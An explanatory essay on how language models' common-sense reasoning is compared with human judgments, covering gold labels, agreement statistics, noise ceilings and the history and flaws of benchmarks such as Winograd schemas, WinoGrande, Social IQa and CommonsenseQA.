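# Comparing the reasoning of language models with human common-sense judgment

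## Common sense, human judgments and five meanings of a match

Common sense is the everyday knowledge and judgment that people use without special training, such as knowing that objects fall when nobody holds them or that a guest who keeps yawning may want to go home. Artificial intelligence researchers have aimed to give it to machines for most of the field's history. Today those machines are usually language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Researchers mostly test a language model for common sense by comparing its answers with human judgments, meaning the answers, ratings or choices that people give to the same items.

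In one such item, the test-taker must choose the cause of "My body cast a shadow over the grass" from two options: the sun was rising, or the grass was cut. *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning* (2020) takes the item from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with an answer key. People got 100% on items of this type, and the best system the benchmark's makers tried got about 74%, a gap that later models closed.

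Suppose ten annotators (people paid or asked to label items) answer the shadow question. Nine choose the sun and one, reading too fast, chooses the grass. The benchmark's maker keeps the majority answer as the gold label, the answer that counts as correct. In some benchmarks, the item's author chooses the gold label and nobody else answers the item. A model then scores 1 if its answer matches the gold label and 0 if it doesn't, and its accuracy is its average score over all items. The final record doesn't include the tenth annotator's answer or how the other nine reached theirs.

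A majority label loses little information in the shadow example. But Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, also report people's answers to the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Of the 21 people who rated it, 12 agreed. A majority rule labels the saying "agree", just as it would if all 21 had agreed, so a model that disagrees loses the point even though nine of the 21 people gave the same answer.

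### Two conceptions of common sense

Whether that model deserves to lose the point depends on what common sense is, and researchers work with two rather different ideas of it.

On one view, common sense is knowledge, meaning true things that nearly everyone knows. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, surveyed research definitions and found that most recent work cites a 2004 paper by Liu and Singh, who wrote of "basic facts and understandings possessed by most people". Examples are that lemons are sour and that you must usually turn the doorknob before you can open a door. On this view, a test item has a correct answer, and a person who gives a different one has made a mistake. The boundary between common sense and textbook knowledge is not sharp. Do and colleagues point to a commonsense benchmark that includes an item on whether electrons are smaller than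 mesons, which few people could have learned from experience. In their own study, the features that best separated commonsense knowledge from textbook knowledge were whether a person could pick it up from experience and whether it rested only on mutual belief.

The other conception, which comes from sociology, defines common sense as the beliefs that members of a community share and know they share. Nguyen and colleagues split this into consensus (people agree with a statement) and awareness (people can tell that others agree with it). Of the people who rated the statement "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed, and all of them thought that most others would. Awareness matters because people constantly act on what they expect others to take for granted. For example, a host who remarks on how late it is expects the guests to understand this as a hint to leave, and to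 realize that the host knows they understand it.

The everyday definition of common sense, "what all sensible people know", does not help in choosing because it is circular. As the University of Pennsylvania's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* page explains, we can tell that people are sensible only by their common sense. The project behind that page, which includes a survey by Whiting and Watts, instead asks people what they believe and what they think others believe.

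The two conceptions differ on whether a shared error can be common sense. Many people believe that the colour red enrages bulls, but bulls are poor at telling red from green and charge at the cape because it moves. This belief is not common sense if common sense is true knowledge, but it is on the sociological conception, where common sense is what a community jointly holds, provided that everyone in the community believes it and expects everyone else to. A model that denies the belief would be right on the first conception but lacking in common sense on the second. Most benchmarks assume that common sense is true knowledge, yet their answer keys are made by asking people, a method that suits the sociological conception.

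### Why people became the answer key

Multiplication has an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so most people can be wrong about 17 × 24. Bar examinations are similar, as Nguyen and colleagues note, because the examiners design the questions to have correct answers. Most everyday questions have no such key. For example, what people think is the only evidence of whether a remark is supportive or a joke is in bad taste.

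Some tasks are defined in terms of human judgment. In textual entailment, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) cites the early definition of the task, under which entailment holds if a typical reader with ordinary background knowledge would infer that the hypothesis is likely true. Its example of such knowledge is that a gunshot victim would not normally wear a big grin, which readers assume even though it does not follow from logic alone. Asking readers is therefore the most direct measurement available.

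Dataset builders also turned to crowds of paid annotators because hardly anyone writes common sense down, so they could not extract it from books. Do and colleagues quote Lenat, who led an early effort to type such knowledge into a computer by hand, on assertions like "You have to be awake to eat". Saying them aloud would confuse or insult the listener, and even children's encyclopedias leave them out.

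The reliability of the resulting answer keys depends on how carefully they were made. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, drew 30 items from each of nine benchmarks and had 117 people rate the answer options on sliders from 0 to 100, with about ten people per item. On average these people matched the gold label 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about supportive language they matched it 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so a model with a perfect score on those items would have disagreed with the participants more often than not. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" has the gold label "unsupportive", but participants placed it at 69 out of 100, on the supportive side. These percentages are approximate, because 30 items is a small sample of a benchmark and there is more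 than one way to convert a slider position into a right or wrong answer.

### Five things a match can mean

A claim that a model is "aligned with human judgments" can mean that it gives the same answer as the majority, gives the same spread of answers as people do, is sensitive to the same features of a case, makes the same errors, or reaches its answers by the same computation. In AI safety, "alignment" has a different meaning, which is fitting a system's goals or behaviour to human values and intentions. A model that is polite in keeping with those values might be poor at predicting what rude people will say. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, explicitly separate the two uses of the word.

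Accuracy against a gold label usually measures whether a model gives *the same answer as the majority*. The same behaviour can score differently when compared with individual answers, as *Fair Like Us?* (2026), a study of judgments about dividing goods fairly, shows with a small example. Suppose four people consider an offered bundle of goods and three accept it. A model that always accepts matches 75% of the individual answers and 100% of the majority answers, since there is only one. The models in the study matched between 55% and 67% of individual answers, and they did best where people agreed most.

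A model with the same spread of answers as the four people accepts three times in four. It matches a randomly chosen person's answer with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, which is lower than the 75% of the model that always accepts. These two meanings therefore conflict, because a developer who tunes a model to predict individuals as often as possible will move it towards the majority answer and away from the human spread. To measure how closely a model matches the spread, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the share of people who give each answer and *q* is the model's share. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Against people who split 75 to 25, a model that splits 70 to 30 has a divergence of 0.006 (with natural logarithms) and one that splits 95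 to 5 has a divergence of 0.23, though both favour the majority answer.

The training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, confusingly also called "alignment", seems to make this worse. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier findings that this training narrows a model's range of opinions towards those of particular groups, and that models predict people's opinions far better before it than after. Even when a model's answers have the same spread as people's, the model may not judge as individuals do. Ying and colleagues give the example of a photographed dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. Averaged over everyone, the answers look like doubt, but nearly every individual is certain. A model that wavered between the two answers would reproduce the average but not the certainty of individuals.

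*The same sensitivity to the features of a case* means that a model's answers change as people's do when a detail of the case changes. Psychologists often test this with short stories, called vignettes, written in several versions that differ in one respect. Suppose 60% of people excuse a man who borrows a neighbour's ladder when the neighbour is away, and 50% excuse him when the neighbour is at home and he could have asked. A model that answers "excuse" 55% of the time in both versions is only five points off each time, but it doesn't reproduce the difference the experiment was designed to test. A model that answers "excuse" 80% and 70% of the time is twenty points off in each version but reproduces the difference exactly. Shah and colleagues warn of the first situation, where a model fits well overall but fails on the contrast that motivated the study.

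Making *the same errors* is a stricter standard than equal accuracy. Suppose a person and a model each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no items correctly. If their errors are independent, they will share about one error and agree on about 82 items. If they miss the same ten items, they agree on all 100, and if they share no errors, they agree on 80. Ying and colleagues use "human-level" for equal accuracy and reserve "human-like" for similar patterns of error, uncertainty and variation. Errors can be counted only when there is a correct answer, so this kind of match makes little sense for items where the community's opinion is the only standard.

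The last meaning is *the same computation*. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) explain it with multiplication in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. One could test whether a model gives the same product as people for any two numbers, or whether it has learned the procedure people use. A long enough table of stored answers would pass the first test but fail the second, unless people were also using a table.

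### Behaviour match and computation match

Hu and colleagues' distinction sorts the five meanings into two groups. The first four are versions of a *behaviour match*, in which the model and people give the same outputs for the same inputs. They differ in which aspect of the outputs has to agree. The fifth is a *computation match*, in which the model and people get from input to output by the same kind of process. If people turn an input *A* into a judgment *M* by a process *f*, and a model turns the same input into *M′* by *f′*, a behaviour match means *M* = *M′* and a computation match means *f* = *f′*.

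How much the difference matters depends on what the model is for. Someone who needs forecasts of what customers will say needs only a behaviour match, provided it holds up on new cases. A psychologist who wants to treat the model as a theory of the mind needs more, and Shah and colleagues hold that behavioural fit is insufficient for this purpose. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) likewise requires performance, internal representations and computations to match together. Its own test compares the geometry of a model's internal representations with people's similarity judgments about triples of concepts. This evidence falls between a behavioural match and an internal one, because it uses the model's internal representations but only people's judgments.

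Hu and colleagues think tests should aim at computation. They concede that every test observes behaviour in some sense, but argue that checking behaviours one at a time is like checking multiplication problems one at a time, which would never end. They also note that an engineer could program a robot to pass the mirror test of self-recognition with a single rule. Their proposal is difficult in practice because nobody knows for certain what *f* is in people. A researcher can more easily show that a model's process differs from some candidate theory of human reasoning than that it matches human reasoning itself.

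Mismatches between machines and people need to be interpreted as cautiously as matches. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a creature knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion under given constraints. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) asks researchers to apply this distinction to machines. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they drop their toys because of poor motor control, not ignorance of gravity. Removing a constraint on performance does not always reveal a hidden competence. A chimpanzee whose trainers replaced speech with sign language, in case its vocal tract was the obstacle, still failed to learn the grammar. Firestone observes that machines can match people for different underlying reasons and can also differ from people despite a similar competence, for instance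 because they must choose from a fixed list of responses where a person could say anything.

The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description make finer distinctions between these kinds of match. The computational level describes what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes which representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level describes how neurons or chips carry out those steps. Marr's computational level concerns which output goes with which input, so Ying and colleagues place a behaviour match there. Despite the similar name, a computation match in Hu and colleagues' sense belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. No one expects brains and computer chips to match at the implementational level.

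### Measuring agreement

Before measuring anything, a researcher has to decide what counts as the model's answer, such as the text it writes or the probability it assigns to the word "yes". Shah and colleagues call this decision a linking hypothesis, and they note that a strong fit under one may disappear under another.

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two parties agree. It can flatter. Take two annotators who ignore the items entirely and each say "yes" 90% of the time at random. They both say "yes" on 81% of items and both say "no" on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement to expect by chance, *p*ₑ, given how often each annotator uses each answer:

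κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

For the inattentive pair, observed and chance agreement are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. If the pair had agreed on 90% of items, kappa would be 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. For two annotators who each say "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore tends to be low when one answer dominates, even among careful annotators. This is a problem for measuring common sense, because almost everybody accepts a typical common-sense statement.

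Kappa in its basic form handles two annotators who both label every item. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, can handle any number of annotators, missing labels and graded ratings. On a seven-point scale with squared distances, a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 unit of disagreement and a 1 against a 7 counts as 36. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that such weighted coefficients may suit many labelling tasks better than kappa, but acknowledge that the weights make the result even harder to interpret. Any single coefficient can also mask differences between annotators and between easy and hard items, as a chapter by Artstein explains. Two annotators could agree on 90 of 100 items by being somewhat careless throughout, or by agreeing on all 80 easy items and labelling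 the other 20 by coin toss.

For ratings, researchers often use Pearson's correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It does not depend on the overall level of the ratings or on how widely they spread. If people's average ratings of three statements are 20, 50 and 80 and a model's are 60, 70 and 80, the correlation is 1, although the model's rating of the first statement is forty points too high. The correlation can also be high when a model's ratings change far too little in response to a change in a vignette.

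### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 1 with human ratings is unrealistic, because different people would give different ratings. Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement would give the same result. To estimate it, a researcher can divide the participants at random into two halves, compute each item's score in each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Nguyen and colleagues did this 1,000 times for their survey, in which an average of 23 people rated each statement, and obtained a mean split-half correlation of 0.60.

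That figure describes samples of half the size, roughly eleven or twelve people per statement. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of a sample *n* times as large as one with reliability *r*:

*r*ₙ = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Doubling the half-samples gives a reliability of 1.2/1.6, or 0.75, for the full survey. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement that any predictor could reach given the noise in the human data, and it can be calculated from the reliability. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the observed variance that comes from the true scores. The best possible predictor's output would equal every true score. Its correlation with the observed scores would be the standard deviation of the true scores divided by that of the observed scores, which is the square root of the reliability.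 The noise ceiling for the full survey is therefore the square root of 0.75, or about 0.87.

Nguyen and colleagues use 0.60 as their baseline for models, which is a fair measure of how well one small group of people predicts another. But a model's scores are compared with the averages of the full sample, where a perfect predictor would reach about 0.87, so a model that equalled the baseline could still improve considerably. The 0.87 is approximate because the formula assumes that the halves are interchangeable, and because the survey's score for a statement is more complicated than a plain average.

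A noise ceiling is specific to a study. With ten times as many raters per statement, the same arithmetic would put the reliability at about 0.97 and the ceiling at 0.98, even if nobody's beliefs changed. When the aim is to predict individuals, however, the limit comes from real differences between people, and recruiting more of them does not raise it. If three people in four accept a bundle of goods, and nothing else is known about them, no predictor can be right about more than 75% of them on average.

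### Agreement without validity

Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure, and consistency cannot establish it. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, compares a mercury thermometer that varies by 0.1 degrees with an infrared one that varies by 0.4. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but if the factory had printed its scale two degrees too high, its readings would be consistent but wrong.

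Annotators can make the same mistakes because they often have similar backgrounds and read the same instructions. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* (2026) discusses a finding that, when people answer questions with two options, their confidence follows how many others choose the same option rather than whether it is correct. The proposed explanation is that people with similar backgrounds draw on the same cues, which shape both their answers and how sure they feel. If so, confident annotators who all agree may be right or may share a misleading cue, and it is impossible to tell which from their agreement or confidence alone. Instructions can have a similar effect. If annotators are told to mark a remark as supportive only if it contains explicit praise, they will agree more because they are looking for praise instead of judging for themselves whether the remark is supportive.

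Disagreement among people is just as ambiguous. Ying and colleagues distinguish items where the evidence leaves the answer open from items where people interpret the question differently. Both produce a spread of answers, but only the first kind provides evidence about how people reason under uncertainty. A model trained to reproduce the spread of answers to a badly worded question would learn how people interpret the wording.

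The item about the shadow on the grass appears to have none of these problems, since everyone picks the sun as the cause. A person might choose it by picturing a low light behind a body, or just by noticing that "shadow" goes with "sun" and not with mown grass. Models and people can both use this association as a shortcut, getting the expected answer without the ability that the test is meant to measure. Unanimous answers to this item do not show which way people or models reached them. A changed item could help show this by setting the scene at midnight and offering as causes that the sun was rising or that a car had turned into the drive with its headlights on.

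## Benchmarks with one right answer: Winograd schemas, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA

Some researchers have built this kind of changed item into the test itself. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two, where the change reverses the right answer. He called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an early example. The best-known pair is:

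- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The test-taker has to say what is too big, or too small. In the first sentence "it" refers to the trophy, and in the second to the suitcase. Most readers work this out without noticing that the pronoun could refer to either.

### Why one word changes

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) set out the rules for Winograd schemas. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, such as "big" or "small". Both sentences mention two parties and contain a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either, and swapping the word changes which party the pronoun refers to. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, and the test-taker chooses between the two parties.

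The swap protects the test against any trick that ignores the changed word. For example, a program that always picks the option mentioned last answers "the suitcase" to both sentences. It is right about "small" and wrong about "big", so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

A program could still exploit the changed word. Levesque and colleagues therefore ruled out pairs like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" (or "carcinogenic"), since pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic. They also rejected "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. A schema had to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would give the answer. It also had to be easy enough for an untrained person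 to answer at once. "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner" fails this second requirement because Frank might be pleased for Bill, so "he" could refer to either man.

If people find the answer obvious, and neither grammar nor word statistics reveals it, they must be using knowledge of the world. In the trophy example, they know that a thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small. Levesque and colleagues inferred that a machine could do better than guessing only by working out what is going on in the sentence. They claimed that such a machine would be doing something we would say shows thinking in people, but did not insist that it would really be thinking.

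The weakest step in this argument is the one about word statistics. A test designer can show that particular statistical methods fail, but not that all of them will. The language models that arrived a few years later learned far subtler patterns from text than the word counts the rules were written to guard against.

### How models reached human scores

Good schemas are hard to write. Davis wrote most of the published collection at about three an hour, and the usual test set has only 273 sentences. The challenge ran as a competition just once, in 2016, when the organizers gave six systems 60 pronoun problems from published texts. The best system got 58% of them right.

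A language model can take the test by comparing the probability of the sentence with "the trophy" in place of "it" to the probability with "the suitcase". *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that model accuracy on the 273 sentences reached 63.7% in 2018, 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November 2019. The two 2019 models were fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further on a narrower dataset, which included many similar pronoun problems. GPT-3 reached 88.3% in 2020 without fine-tuning.

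The best model of 2019 scored 90.1%, slightly below one estimate of human accuracy and slightly above another. People got 92.1% in a study that used 143 of the schemas. Another paper reported 86.5% for crowd workers on all 273 sentences, but only in a footnote and without describing its method.

### Why its own researchers did not declare success

Kocijan led the work on the system that scored 72.5%, and Davis and Morgenstern helped design the challenge. Yet they and their co-authors concluded that the challenge had not been an adequate test of commonsense reasoning, though it was easy for people and easy to mark, as they had hoped.

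Some of the schemas were not Google-proof, as simple associations point to the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. For instance, when a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, "repaired" goes with "roof". These sentences alone cannot explain the high scores, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would average about 57%. Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who attributed the apparent progress to lax scoring, remaining clues in the sentences and knowledge leaking in from large training sets. Models did much worse once the researchers corrected for these problems.

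Kocijan and colleagues see a more general mistake in assuming that a machine must do a task by the same method people use. People seem to resolve the pronoun in the trophy sentence using their knowledge of sizes and containers, which also helps them pack a box or follow a film in which somebody packs one. A model that has learned to resolve pronouns may not be able to use what it has learned for anything else. Models that chose the right answer also often failed to pick the correct explanation for it.

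The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email in 2011 that the challenge would attract engineers with clever tricks for one narrow problem. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), published before the scores reached 90%, examined whether high scores on Winograd schemas and a similar benchmark show that a system has common sense.

Kocijan and colleagues also wrote that the language models of the time often gave nonsensical answers and showed little sign of consistent common sense. Models have since become far more capable, but their point about the test still holds. Systems with obvious gaps in their common sense could score 90%, so that score is weak evidence that any later system has common sense, even if it does.

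### WinoGrande and automatic filtering

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to fix the Winograd format by collecting many more examples and automatically removing those with clues to the answer. Crowd workers wrote about 77,000 sentences in pairs, and three other workers checked each sentence. The researchers kept the 68% for which most checkers chose the right answer, the checkers found one option clearly more plausible, and nearby words alone didn't give the answer away.

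To filter the sentences, Sakaguchi and colleagues first used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers. They then trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists to predict whether the first or the second option was right. A sentence became a candidate for removal if at least three quarters of the classifiers tested on it chose the right option. The researchers discarded the 500 easiest candidates, trained new classifiers on the remaining sentences, and repeated this until there were fewer than 500 candidates. One discarded pair was about a monkey that loved the balls and ignored the blocks because he found them exciting (or dull). A program can solve this pair by matching the positive word with the thing the monkey loved, without using any knowledge of monkeys or toys.

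About 12,300 sentences remained. People answered 94% of them correctly, and the best model 79.1%. The human score is high partly because the researchers had already dropped every sentence on which at least two of the three checkers chose the wrong option.

The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, which was a serious drawback because a sentence without its twin loses the protection that the swap provides. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the surviving sentences have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. They also found sentences that contain their own answer. In one, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the model must decide whether this is because the tables or the tablecloths "were square".

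The gap between models and people also soon narrowed. A model fine-tuned on several commonsense datasets scored 91.3%. *WinoWhat* (2025), which introduces paraphrased WinoGrande sentences, lists GPT-4 at 87.5% when given only a few examples.

### Answering without the question

A shortcut is easiest to detect when a model can answer without information it should need. In an answer-only test, the researcher shows the model the options without the question. If the options contain no clues, the model should do no better than chance.

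In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022) ran this test on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They scored each option by the average log-probability the model gave its words, first with the question before it and then without the question, and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. Their four benchmarks were WinoGrande, Social IQa (questions about social situations), PIQA (choosing between two ways of doing an everyday physical task) and HellaSwag (choosing among four endings to a short description).

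| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | With the question | Gain from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22 points |
| PIQA | 50.0% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 7 points |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 14 points |
| WinoGrande | 50.0% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 20 points |

Gopher beat chance by 30 points on PIQA and 17 on Social IQa when it saw both the question and the answer options. With the options alone, it still beat chance by 23 points on PIQA, but by only 3 on Social IQa. Larger models were also better at answering from the options alone. On HellaSwag, the options-only score rose from 25.8% for the smallest model to 57.0% for Gopher, so part of the improvement with size did not come from understanding the situation described. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how much the question raises the score, as well as the score itself.

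Their forecast has held up less well. Extrapolating from six model sizes, they estimated that a model would need more than 100 trillion parameters to match people on three of the four benchmarks, including WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* reports that Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scores 83.7% on WinoGrande. Gemma 2 is a tenth of Gopher's size and scores well above it, so increasing model size is clearly not the only way to improve scores.

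The result of an answer-only test also depends on whether the model has trained on the benchmark. In *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large, which is older and much smaller than Gopher, on their own questions using only the answer options. It scored 45.5%, compared with 36.3% for Gopher without fine-tuning. Training examples can evidently teach a model what right answers in a particular dataset tend to look like. With the full question, BERT-large scored 66.0%.

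The options-only test measures how much of its score a model could have earned without reading the question. This is an upper limit on how much it did earn that way. A model with a high options-only score may still use the question when it has one, just as a crossword solver who could have filled in a word from the crossing letters may have worked it out from the clue.

### Where the gold labels came from

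The right answer to a Winograd schema is usually beyond dispute, but other benchmarks ask about feelings, motives and typical places, where the answer key depends on the judgment of a few people.

Sap and colleagues built Social IQa from a database of short events, such as a person spilling something on the floor. Crowd workers turned each event into a small story ("Alex spilled the food she just prepared"), wrote a question about it ("What will Alex want to do next?") and supplied right and wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers were right answers to a different question about the same story. "Have slippery hands", for instance, explains why the food fell but is not what Alex will want to do next. This made the wrong answers similar in style to the right ones. For the questions used in testing, five other workers each chose an answer. The majority choice became the gold label, and the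 researchers discarded questions with no majority. New workers later matched the gold labels on 87% of one sample and 84% of another.

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, fixed each question's gold label before anyone had answered it. They took linked concepts from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday relations, such as "river" with "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", all places where a river might be. A worker wrote one question for each place, so that only that place would be the right answer, and then added two more wrong options. The question for "bridge" was "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" Two other workers then tried each question, and it stayed in the dataset if at least one chose the intended answer.

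This is a lenient check. If a question is so unclear that only half of all people would choose the intended answer, there is still a 75% chance (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) that at least one of two checkers chooses it and the question survives. One question in the dataset is where you may be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop. The gold label is "iowa", and "town" counts as wrong. Ten writers produced more than 85% of the questions. When Talmor and colleagues put 100 questions to five new workers each, the majority vote matched the gold label 88.9% of the time.

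### The audit by Palta and colleagues

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) checked both answer keys in a different way. They reasoned that the right answer to a commonsense question should be the most plausible one, and that people can judge an answer's plausibility without seeing the other choices.

Palta and colleagues drew 125 questions each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, with a total of 1,000 answer options. Five people rated each option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody rated more than one option for the same question. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.46 for Social IQa and 0.64 for CommonsenseQA. Palta and colleagues suspect that agreement was lower for Social IQa because social situations are harder to judge.

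In 22.4% of the questions, 28 from each benchmark, the option with the highest average rating was not the gold label. One of them is how Ash, who "redeemed themselves after retaking the test they failed", will feel as a result.

| Option | Five ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" has the highest average rating, and all five people who rated it called it likely or very likely, but a model that answers "proud" loses the point because it is not the gold label. The three feelings also don't exclude one another, and most people in Ash's position would probably have all of them.

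The item also shows how little evidence five ratings provide. If the one person who gave "relieved" a 2 had given it a 5, "relieved" and "proud" would have tied at 4.8. This problem is probably common in the audit. Across all the Social IQa questions, the top option's average rating was only 0.12 points above the gold label's (3.98 against 3.86). All of that difference comes from the 22.4% of questions where the two options differ, so the top option led by roughly half a point on average in those questions. The lead was slightly smaller for CommonsenseQA. With five raters per option, one or two unusual ratings can produce a lead of this size, so some of the 56 mismatches are likely to be noise.

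They are not all noise, though. Palta and colleagues read the 56 questions and found a visible fault in all but a few. The most common faults were ambiguous questions and answers that did not fit the question's wording. They also read another 56 questions from the rest of the sample, and the large majority had no prominent fault.

The researchers then compared how well people and GPT-4 matched the gold labels when given all the options together. "Sound" here means the gold label was also the most plausible option.

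| Questions | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, problematic | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Social IQa, sound | 94.4% | 89.9% |
| CommonsenseQA, problematic | 70.4% | 59.3% |
| CommonsenseQA, sound | 92.6% | 92.0% |

GPT-4 was level with people on the sound CommonsenseQA questions. It was 3.1 points behind on the full set, and about five sixths of that gap came from the problematic questions, which made up less than a quarter of the total. On Social IQa, the problematic questions account for slightly over half of a 7.4-point gap. The gaps in the overall scores therefore largely reflect how GPT-4 and people respond to problematic questions, rather than a difference in common sense. However, the groups of problematic questions are small, and a single answer changes their scores by almost four points.

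### Why annotators disagree

Raters scored "accomplished" for Ash anywhere from 2 to 5. Someone who gave a low rating might have misread the question. The question might also be ambiguous, since raters aren't told whether Ash passed comfortably or barely. Or the raters might have understood the question the same way but disagreed about how people feel after a second attempt.

People's common-sense judgments can differ with their background. In one Winograd schema, Bob paid for Charlie's college education and Charlie now acts as though it never happened. The reader must decide which of them is "hurt" or, in the other version, "ungrateful". Kocijan and colleagues remark that this schema may not work so well where college is nearly free. Palta and colleagues' annotators all lived in the United States, so their audit could not detect differences between countries.

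Asking more people helps separate slips from the other causes of disagreement. Careless answers should become a small, scattered minority, while an ambiguous question or a real difference of view should keep dividing people however many answer. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items and called the result ChaosNLI. Most are textual entailment items, in which people mark a statement about a short context as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The rest offer two explanations of how one event led to another. To keep out careless workers, the researchers mixed in items on which nearly everyone agrees and blocked anyone who got too many wrong.

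Two of their items show the difference between a poor label and a lasting disagreement. In the first, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators marked this as correct, which made "correct" the gold label, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither", presumably because headphones can be silent. In the second, a person is gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The original five split three to two for "correct" and the new hundred split 50 to 50, so adding more annotators would not produce a meaningful majority.

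Across the three benchmarks in ChaosNLI, the majority answer changed for about 11%, 25% and 32% of the items. The two higher figures come from items that Nie and colleagues selected because only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The changed items make up about 4% and 5% of the full sets from which they were selected. The 11% comes from a set they did not preselect, but each of its original labels came from a single annotation.

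Small panels make such changes unavoidable. If 60% of people would choose one answer and 40% another, the majority of a five-person panel will pick the less popular answer about 32% of the time.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had reached a similar conclusion in 2019, in a study that Nie and colleagues took as their model. They asked 50 people per item to rate on a graded scale how far one sentence supports another, and found that the disagreements were reproducible. A second group of annotators would disagree on much the same items, which would not happen if the disagreements came from inattention.

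Persistent disagreement among the annotators rules out slips as the main cause, but it could still come from either ambiguous wording or a difference of view. Half of the annotators may have taken "falling to safety" to imply an emergency, while the others thought only of a safe landing. A researcher could add that the person had jumped for sport and ask again. If the annotators then agreed, the original wording had caused the split.

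Models also did worse on items that people disagreed about. The models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 were nearly perfect on the items with the most human agreement and barely better than guessing on those with the least. They could hardly have done better on the low-agreement items, because the labels were close to random.

### The case for single labels

Palta and colleagues criticize the benchmarks' labels, but they also provide the best evidence for them. Besides collecting the ratings, they had five to ten people look at each whole question and choose the best answer. Agreement was higher than for the ratings, with an alpha of 0.66 for Social IQa and 0.71 for CommonsenseQA. The majority chose the gold label on over 87% of the questions in each benchmark.

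A multiple-choice question requires only that one option be better than the others, and people may well agree on which one that is even when they disagree about how plausible each option is. The model's task is also to choose among the options. Judged by whether they mark the best option, most of the labels are right. A single label is easy to score, and if two models both lose points on the same faulty questions, those faults may not affect which model scores higher.

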